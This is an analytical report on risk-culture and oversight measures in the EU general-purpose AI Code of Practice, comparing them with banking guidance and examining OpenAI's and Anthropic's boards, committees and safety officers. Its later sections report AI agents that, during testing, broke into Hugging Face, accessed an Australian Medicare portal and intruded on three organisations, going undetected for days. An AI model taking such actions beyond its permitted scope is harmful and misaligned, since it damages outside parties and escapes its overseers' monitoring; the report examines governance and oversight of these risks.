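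Anonymous surveys should find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risk, know the channels for doing so, and understand the Framework. A company-wide average can hide discomfort within the safety team. Suppose that at Tarnholm, 90% of the 1,940 people outside the safety team are comfortable, but only 30% of the 60 people inside it are. The company can truthfully report a figure of 88%. An outsider would need results by department, the response rate and the exact questions to interpret that figure. Asking whether people have kept a concern to themselves in the past year is probably more revealing than asking how comfortable they feel. In very small teams, however, a breakdown by team can reveal who gave which answer. Nuclear plants have much longer experience with surveys of this kind than AI companies do.

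Another indicator is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports appropriately. A company can inflate its numbers by counting every complaint about a manager or an expenses claim, and it can close each report by simply marking it "reviewed". The AI Office would learn more from seeing only the reports about systemic risk, with the time each took, its outcome and any change that followed. A year without such reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that staff were afraid to report problems.

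The easiest indicator to verify is whether the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy readily available. One email a year and a page on the website are enough to meet it, and the Code does not set out what the policy must contain. Publication still has some value, because journalists, lawyers and former staff can compare the policy with the company's employment contracts.

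The last indicator is that the company does not retaliate against people who give information about systemic risks to the authorities. A company cannot fully prove this, and few employees ever go to an authority, so it may have a clean record simply because no employee has done so. A company could track the reviews, pay, promotions and departures of people who raised concerns, compare them with those of similar colleagues, and have somebody outside their management chain review the differences. The Code does not ask for this, and on paper one sentence in the staff handbook is enough.

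### How non-retaliation became an example

The third draft covered non-retaliation in a separate commitment, II.13. Signatories would commit not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers at least once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such information. Commitment II.10, which became Commitment 8, covered responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

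The final text lists non-retaliation as the seventh example under Measure 8.3 and drops the duty to tell staff about the AI Office's mailbox. Workers may instead hear once a year about the company's own policy, which might not explain how to reach the AI Office.

The wording now covers "any person", not only workers, and lists forms of retaliation, including legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information. The text also refers to "publishing or providing information", and since nobody publishes something to an authority, it may protect people who go to the press. A company would no doubt argue that the later words "to competent authorities" limit both verbs. Neither version expressly protects someone who only complains to a manager, which matters because most concerns presumably start there.

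The chairs did not explain the change in the statement they published with the final text, which referred only in general terms to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". One likely reason is that they were cutting the number of commitments. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* describes a similar cut in the detail on risk frameworks, with more weight on general principles. The drafters may also have preferred to leave retaliation to existing law, because a recital makes clear that Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under the EU Whistleblower Directive, which has its own rules on retaliation. Another likely reason is that Article 55 does not mention staff, so a separate commitment on retaliation would have had little support in the Act.

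The chairs' own statement weakens the argument from existing law, because it gives whistleblower protection as an example of a legal gap that the EU needs to fill. The chairs wanted the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel that allows anonymous communication and gives users the same rights as national channels, including response deadlines and clarity about trade secrets. They would have had little reason to ask for this if the law already protected these workers well.

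The change also matters for enforcement. Under the third draft, a company that dismissed an engineer for writing to the AI Office would have broken a specific promise. Now it would fail one of seven indicators, and it could cite good survey results and a well-used hotline as evidence of a healthy culture overall. The AI Office could reply that a company can hardly promote a healthy risk culture while punishing people who report risks. That argument is strong, but it would require the AI Office to judge the whole company rather than settle a simple question of fact.

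### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

Banking supervisors faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted on its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013) and published a final version in April 2014. In its announcement, the FSB (2014) described weaknesses in risk culture as a root cause of the crisis.

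The consultation text groups its indicators under four headings: tone from the top, accountability, effective challenge, and incentives. The final version renamed one of them "effective communication and challenge", as Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) records. Measure 8.3 uses nearly the same words in "clear communication and challenge". Every indicator in the Code has a counterpart in the FSB's 2013 text:

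| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Counterpart in the 2013 text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Tone from the top | The FSB also wants boards to monitor the actual culture, including among middle managers |
| Communication and challenge | Effective challenge | The FSB wants regular assessments of how open each layer of management is to dissent |
| Incentives and independence | Incentives, and the standing of the risk function | The FSB wants risk conduct to influence pay, promotion and hiring |
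| Anonymous surveys | Assessments of whether staff know how to escalate concerns and believe they can dissent | The FSB mentions surveys only as one possible source of evidence |
| Channels that staff use | Mechanisms for raising concerns and acting on them | The FSB includes discomfort without a specific allegation |
| Annual information on the whistleblower policy | Whistleblowing that leaders encourage and employees understand | The Code adds a yearly reminder |
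| No retaliation | Treatment of whistleblowers that is clear and followed in practice | The Code lists forms of retaliation |

The largest omission concerns accountability. Under the FSB's text, employees face consequences for excessive risk-taking even when it made money. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a product manager who skips a required test and launches the model without incident. Measure 8.1 of the Code assigns responsibility for the risk, but no indicator in Measure 8.3 covers consequences for that manager.

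The FSB wants supervisors to consider its indicators together, warning that looking at each in isolation would miss the many sides of risk culture. The Code joins the items on its list with "and/or", so a company can choose among them.

The FSB wrote for supervisors who inspect the same banks year after year and can speak to people throughout them. It tells them to treat culture as part of continuous supervision, look for the causes behind their findings, and raise those causes with the board. The AI Office has no comparable history with AI developers and, at least for now, will mostly read documents. Indicators that lead an experienced bank inspector to look further may therefore become a checklist when a company reports on itself to the AI Office.

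### Whether outsiders can measure culture

Even bank supervisors were unsure how to use the FSB's approach. Tapestry Networks' *Developing effective and sustainable risk cultures in banks* (2014) reported that they commonly struggled to understand, from outside, the values that drive an organisation's behaviour. Some did not know when to intervene if they suspected a cultural problem, or how a bank could later show that it had fixed one.

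One respondent to the FSB's consultation wanted a set of key risk culture indicators to make measurement more objective, while Paradigm Risk Consulting's *Submission to FSB in response to their Guidance on Supervisory Interaction* complained of a "risk culture bandwagon". The sceptics have a point, because once a regulator publishes the signs it looks for, companies have a reason to produce them even if they lack the culture, and numerical indicators make this easier.

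The best evidence that one of these signs is informative comes from company hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems. The reports were made between 2004 and 2017, according to an article by Welch in Security Magazine.

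Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This supports the explanation that reports let managers hear about problems early enough to solve them. If more reports simply meant that a company had more problems, more fines and lawsuits should have followed.

The two researchers gave figures from an earlier version of the study, with just over 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They compared companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies typically vary. Heavier use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% lower total settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. They found no evidence that heavier use was associated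 with more reports to regulators, which should reassure managers who fear that a hotline encourages employees to report externally.

These associations do not show that the hotlines caused the difference. Well-run companies may both promote their hotlines and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. In one subsample, companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, which fits that explanation. The researchers also could not read the reports, so they could count them but not judge how serious they were.

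The subject matter of the reports is a bigger obstacle to applying the findings to AI. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, even though a 2002 US law had required the systems specifically for accounting complaints. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of systemic risk, because a dangerous model may not lead to any lawsuits until it causes a disaster.

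The study does give the AI Office a reason not to treat a high number of reports as a bad sign. If the AI Office did so, companies would learn to discourage reports. A high total does not prove that a culture is healthy either, because most reports at an AI developer might be about pay and harassment. Reports about systemic risk could number only three or four a year even at a large developer, which is too few for statistics, so the AI Office would learn more by reading the files.

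## OpenAI's board, safety committee and advisory group

OpenAI has an internal group of safety advisers, a board committee that can stop a release, and a charity that controls the whole company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured formal commitments on much of this structure. OpenAI therefore covers the oversight part of Measure 8.1 fairly well. It is harder to find a top executive there who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research.

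### The foundation and the company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later built its business in a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of that business. State attorneys general supervise charities in the US, and OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge after those of Delaware and California intervened. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which Delaware agreed not to object. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over it.

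OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter). The foundation owns about a quarter of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Its control comes from a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the foundation's board can also remove them. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

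Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The board itself decides who meets that test.

The bigger weakness is that the same people can sit on both boards. Delaware required only two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. Directors who serve on both must take annual training on their duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

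In September 2026, about seven weeks before the one-year deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control, to its board. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he counts towards the two directors Delaware requires. California's wording instead refers to a "current" foundation director in addition to the chair. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count and OpenAI needed to move an existing director off the company's board.

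### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee's first version was hard to call independent. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of its four leading members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The new chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who served alongside Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman (Engadget, *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*).

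Under the 2025 agreements, the committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. It oversees safety and security in the development and release of models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own rules. A contract between the foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send that contract to the California attorney general and give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

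Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors receive. This access is useful but limited, because executives largely decide what directors receive. If they leave a worrying test result out of the board papers, Kolter does not get it either. An audit team that reported directly to him would help him learn of such results.

The memorandum's terms on resources are more generous than those of Measure 8.2. The company must give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could use this access to borrow engineers and have them repeat an evaluation. But those engineers would still depend on the company for promotion, and OpenAI has not disclosed any staff or budget of the committee's own.

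Christiano joined both the board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while stressing that these were subjective guesses. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he might not count as independent under a strict definition, but his published views suggest that he will be hard to reassure.

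### Who decides on a release

The Safety Advisory Group sits below the board and consists of OpenAI leaders from different departments. It reviews the evidence on a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main internal rulebook on severe risks, "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. In the first version of the rulebook, from 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The group therefore advises executives and cannot be the independent body described in Measure 8.1.

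Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Staff test the model, the advisory group recommends limits on who may use it, and leadership accepts or rejects those limits. The safety committee can then demand stricter limits or stop the release.

Some press accounts, such as *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, give the committee the final decision on new models, including GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI began to release in September. They are right in the sense that the committee can overrule the executives, but it is less clear whether a release has to wait for the committee's vote. The term "approval right" suggests that it does, while the "oversight" in the Preparedness Framework could also mean that the committee steps in only when something worries it. In that case, a model would be released on schedule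 if nobody told the committee about a problem.

### How the bodies fit Measure 8.1

OpenAI responds publicly to the Code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers a California law on advanced AI. This public version is a summary, so the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may fill some of the gaps below.

| Responsibility | Who appears to hold it | Fit with the presumption | Missing from the public summary |
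|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | The foundation's committee and, for EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Good for the committee, doubtful for the Irish board | Whether the Irish directors are independent |
| Risk ownership | The executives who run research and product | Probably good | Which executive owns which risk |
| Risk support and monitoring | The head of safety, with her subject leads | Poor if they all work under a research executive | Any monitor outside research |
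| Risk assurance | Legal and compliance reviews, a yearly assessment, outside security audits | Doubtful | Any internal audit of systemic risk |

The Framework gives systemic risk oversight "for EU purposes" to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU. This makes sense legally, since the Code addresses the provider. But a whole board is not a specific committee, and a subsidiary's board answers to the parent company whose research it is supposed to oversee. The foundation's committee is much better placed to qualify, as a "suitable independent body". OpenAI would have a stronger claim to the presumption if it named that committee as the overseer for the EU too. At present the Framework only requires OpenAI to present material changes in the document to both bodies.

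Ownership is the easiest of the four to put right, because OpenAI would mostly have to write down which executive answers for what.

Monitoring is the main difficulty, and it became harder in July 2026. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving in a wider reshuffle. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over his role. Amelia Glaese is now vice president of research and safety, a title that combines the two jobs a company must separate to earn the presumption.

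A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts. Both agree that separate leads now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI added that they all report to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. For the Code, Jain's place in the company matters more than whether the team still exists. OpenAI called the people under her "research leaders", and if she reports to Glaese, the whole reporting line is within research.

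OpenAI has said it wants safeguards earlier in development, which is a good reason to keep the staff who build them in research. But the company would still need a monitor outside research. The chief compliance officer or the general counsel, both of whom may propose changes to the Framework, could take on that role if they had their own evaluators.

For assurance, the Framework refers to legal and compliance reviews of whether risk management follows the document. An assessment of whether the Framework is adequate, done at least every 12 months, comes closer to what the Code means by assurance. However, the two boards are only sure to hear about this assessment if it leads to a material change in the text, so one that wrongly found the Framework adequate would not have to reach them. The outside audits that OpenAI lists concern information security. The company's board must also have an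 Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, but the memorandum does not assign it systemic risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from high-risk industries. OpenAI was one of eight companies that got no credit for a dedicated executive risk officer. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a company with a good audit team would score badly if its document were vague.

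On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), its account of how its practice matches EU rules. It describes testing before release, published reports on each major model, outside testers and the two frameworks. Its list of what the frameworks cover includes risk assessment, security, incident response and updates, but not the allocation of responsibility, which has its own chapter in the Frontier Governance Framework. The account names no responsible officer or committee and does not mention the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month.

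### Altman's dismissal and return in 2023

Formal powers of this kind have failed at OpenAI before. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors gave staff no specific example. Nearly all employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board. The fourth, D'Angelo, later joined the safety committee.

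The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because the people who did the work and the company that paid for much of it both preferred him to the directors. The foundation's present power to remove directors of the company has the same weakness. The safety committee's power to halt a release is probably easier to use, because halting one release is a smaller step and affects staff and investors less. Halting the company's most valuable product would still meet some of the same resistance, and directors would need to explain their reasons better than they did in 2023.

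### Who knew and who decided in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, the same weekend that reports of Heidecke's departure appeared. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company found that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

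That delay was mainly a monitoring failure. OpenAI has since set up a system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

The attack also happened during testing, before any release decision, so the safety committee's best-known power, halting releases, did not apply. The committee's mandate does include development, but the Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use of models only "in some cases". The Irish board is even less directly involved, since its role concerns models in the EU and these agents were running in an internal test. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, so the AI Office could reasonably ask about this gap.

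OpenAI first stopped certain work in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it paused internal activities involving Astra because the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in OpenAI's rulebook. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that many Astra and cyber projects would also wait until they met a tougher security standard.

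The executives who explained this to the press came from research. Glaese told reporters that people could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of the urgency. The pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI's risk owners can stop their own projects even when that delays work. They are much weaker evidence of oversight, because OpenAI has not made clear whether the committee ordered the pauses, approved them or only heard about them.

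On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, and the release to selected customers began two days later. This was the most important release decision the committee had faced. 凤凰网 reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by 10 September and that OpenAI did not answer questions about his position. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee questioned the release hard or approved it with little scrutiny. A committee can do its job in private, and a chair who argued with executives in the newspapers might soon stop hearing from them, but a short published statement of what the committee reviewed and required would be enough to show the difference.

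In August OpenAI also learned that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, response teams investigate an incident and OpenAI then considers whether it has to report it. The framework does not specify who makes that decision or require anyone to tell the committee. Incident response is part of risk ownership, so a Signatory should be able to name the executive who decided when to notify the Australian government.

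At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The committee exists to produce outcomes like this, but executives can also shelve a model themselves, so the outcome does not show who made the decision. If Altman and his researchers acted before the committee had to, the lower levels of the structure worked, but if the committee forced the decision on them, that would be the first good answer to Weissman's complaint.

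### Changes since the summer

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. This affects its position under the Code because the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the details of how OpenAI decides on releases. OpenAI has promised to publish a log of material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, but it could change who approves a model by rewriting the appendix, without changing the Frontier Governance Framework itself. The California attorney general would get advance notice only if the change affected the committee's authority.

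In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, compares the programme with Altman's earlier promise of "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

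The rule on conversations is the most damaging restriction, because an employee who thinks a manager has played down a test result is unlikely to tell an assessor who must first inform the company. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to give the public a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk. To count as external assurance under Measure 8.1, the assessors' conclusions would also have to reach the board or another independent body. The assessors could both inform the public and provide that assurance if they had a standing right to report to Kolter's committee without going through the executives whose work they assess.

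## Anthropic's trust, board and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a trust whose members hold no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors, but it gives no outside body a general power to halt releases like the one OpenAI's safety committee has. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to develop or release a model. The officer's job combines tasks that Measure 8.1 separates.

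### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But that legal form doesn't make them accountable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's solution, a special class of stock that only the trust holds and that lets it elect and remove a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. The trust also receives notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but the description mentions no right to block them.

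The trust was designed for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The trustees now choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic.

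The trustees can change the arrangement by agreement with either the board or the other stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic's description gives no percentages, so a reader can't tell whether a few big investors could reach the threshold together.

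### The board and the stock market listing

Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The other six directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. The trust's appointees can therefore outvote the two executives and any director whom investors elect.

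Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. According to its *Announcements*, it began its roadshow of investor presentations on 10 November 2026. US exchanges generally require a listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors. Such a committee mainly oversees the accounts, so the listing will help Anthropic under the Code only if the committee's mandate also covers systemic risk. Anthropic's rules on AI risk refer to the board as a whole and do not mention a committee.

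### The officer's duties

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary rulebook on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists six duties for the officer:

- propose changes to the policy as needed;
- approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- review major contracts for consistency with the policy;
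- oversee how the company implements the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources;
- receive and address reports of possible non-compliance;
- make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The policy calls the officer "a designated member of staff". It does not require the officer to be a senior executive and does not specify who appoints or dismisses them.

Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves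 a material safety risk.

These rules are much more specific than the indicators in Measure 8.3. Their main weakness is that the policy does not specify who investigates complaints. An officer who approved a release could investigate a complaint that the release broke the policy, unless the complaint also accused the officer.

### Who reviews a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it considers them justified. Internal experts write the report and collect criticism from colleagues. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy does not cover what happens if the two disagree.

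The board and the trust normally receive the report, along with the internal criticism, after that decision. They have to give their own approval only when a decision to move forward relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

Outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic considers able to automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. It is becoming harder for Anthropic to judge whether a model can automate AI research. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but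 with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

The trust can ask for an outside review at any other time, and the reviewers need its approval. It gained both powers on 29 April 2026, along with a right to regular briefings, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticism if it leaves out confidential information.

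Anthropic's staff are a further check, though a weaker one than before. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to see the full Risk Report. Now at least 200 employees see it and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the content is too sensitive for a fast-growing workforce. The change is understandable, but it means employees who disagree with a report's conclusion may not have seen all the evidence behind it.

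### How the bodies fit Measure 8.1

Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy is only a partial guide to what the company tells the AI Office. The Framework that Anthropic submits under the Code may therefore name people the policy does not mention.

| Responsibility | Who appears to hold it | Fit with the presumption | Missing from the policy |
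|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | The board, with some help from the trust | Uncertain | A board committee for systemic risk, or a clear mandate for the trust |
| Risk ownership | The chief executive and the officer | Probably good in practice | The heads of research and product |
| Risk support and monitoring | The officer | Depends on the officer's other job | A rule that keeps the officer out of research and product |
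| Risk assurance | Outside reviewers and a yearly check of procedures | Partial | An internal audit function |

On paper, the Responsible Scaling Officer looks like the monitor, because reviewing contracts, checking resources and receiving complaints all involve watching over other people's work. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies and found that only Anthropic documented an executive risk officer in any detail.

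But approving a model's release is a decision about the risk itself, which is closer to owning the risk than to monitoring it. A monitor can have the power to refuse a release, just as a food safety department can hold back a batch. However, the officer and the chief executive make the final determination together, so the officer would later monitor a decision that he or she helped to make.

The officer's other job matters even more. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. A chief science officer who leads research can own the risk but cannot be the separate monitor that the presumption requires. Anthropic could solve this by giving the monitoring duties to an executive with no part in research or product, while Kaplan or whoever holds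 the post keeps approving releases.

Anthropic's assurance is better developed than OpenAI's, but it has a gap. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review is designed not to assess whether the results were good, and the policy does not require anyone to send it to the board. The outside review of a Risk Report is closer to what the Code means by assurance because it examines the quality of the reasoning, but it is usually optional.

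### Can the trust count as an independent body?

The presumption does not require an independent body to be part of the company, so the trust's position outside Anthropic is not an obstacle.

The best guide to what "independent" means here is the glossary's definition of "independent external", a term the Code uses for other purposes. It requires freedom from the company's control and from financial, operational and management dependence on it. The trustees do well on financial independence. Anthropic chose the first trustees but is only consulted on new ones. The trust does worse on operational independence, because the company's managers write the briefings and Risk Reports that it reads.

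It is harder to show that Anthropic has made the trust responsible for overseeing systemic risk. Electing directors is a way of overseeing a company, but the Code asks for oversight of the processes that assess and mitigate systemic risk. The powers the trust gained in April bring it closer to that role. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the board and the trust now share this oversight, but its case would be much stronger if its Framework assigned the responsibility to the trust, with staff to support it.

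### How much independence the trust provides

Anthropic argues that the trust changes directors' incentives. Directors usually answer to stockholders and often own stock themselves, so they tend to favour returns when safety is expensive. The trust is a stockholder that gains nothing from a higher share price, and directors who want to keep a seat it fills have to satisfy it. Shah, the trust's chair, described its role as appointing directors who ensure that the company "responsibly balances" its commitments to stockholders and to its public mission. The trust can appoint a majority of the board, which makes it stronger than a purely advisory council.

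The same description can also support the argument that the trust is weak. If enough stockholders agree, they can rewrite the powers of the trust that is supposed to restrain them. Anthropic calls the trust an experiment that it is not yet ready to recommend to others, and does not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions. Those could well include model releases, since Anthropic releases a model every few weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, credits Anthropic with a unique governance structure but says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that its safety culture is inadequate.

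I think the sceptics are right that replacing directors is too slow to stop a release next week, but Anthropic is right that it could change who runs the company within a year. The trust can also comment publicly, as it does at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the first of a yearly series. But directors who dismissed a popular founder would need staff and investors to accept the decision, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

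### The end of the pledge to pause

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The commitment allowed some flexibility. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

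Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk. In other situations it may pause, but it has not promised to.

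Under the current rules, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, the board made the decision, and the trust could advise against it but not block it. The policy's changelog records neither a vote nor the trust's advice. The trust received its new powers over outside review two months later, but the changelog does not connect them with the loss of the pledge.

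The trust now has a veto in roughly the situations where the pledge used to apply. If Anthropic has a dangerous model without adequate safeguards and wants to continue because its rivals are just as dangerous, the new policy calls for the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report that makes this argument. The old policy called for a pause. The approval is a real check, but the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role". Risk Reports also don't accompany each release, so approval could come late.

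Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin listed the change among reasons to doubt the company. Dario Amodei answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model. The delay is fair evidence that Anthropic can hold back without a pledge, but it does not show what the board or the trust would do if Amodei wanted to go ahead.

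### The breaches disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The break-ins dated back to April. The policy does not make any executive responsible for such incidents. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for implementing the policy, but a misconfigured test that harms an outside company may not breach it. If it doesn't, the rule on promptly notifying the board would not apply.

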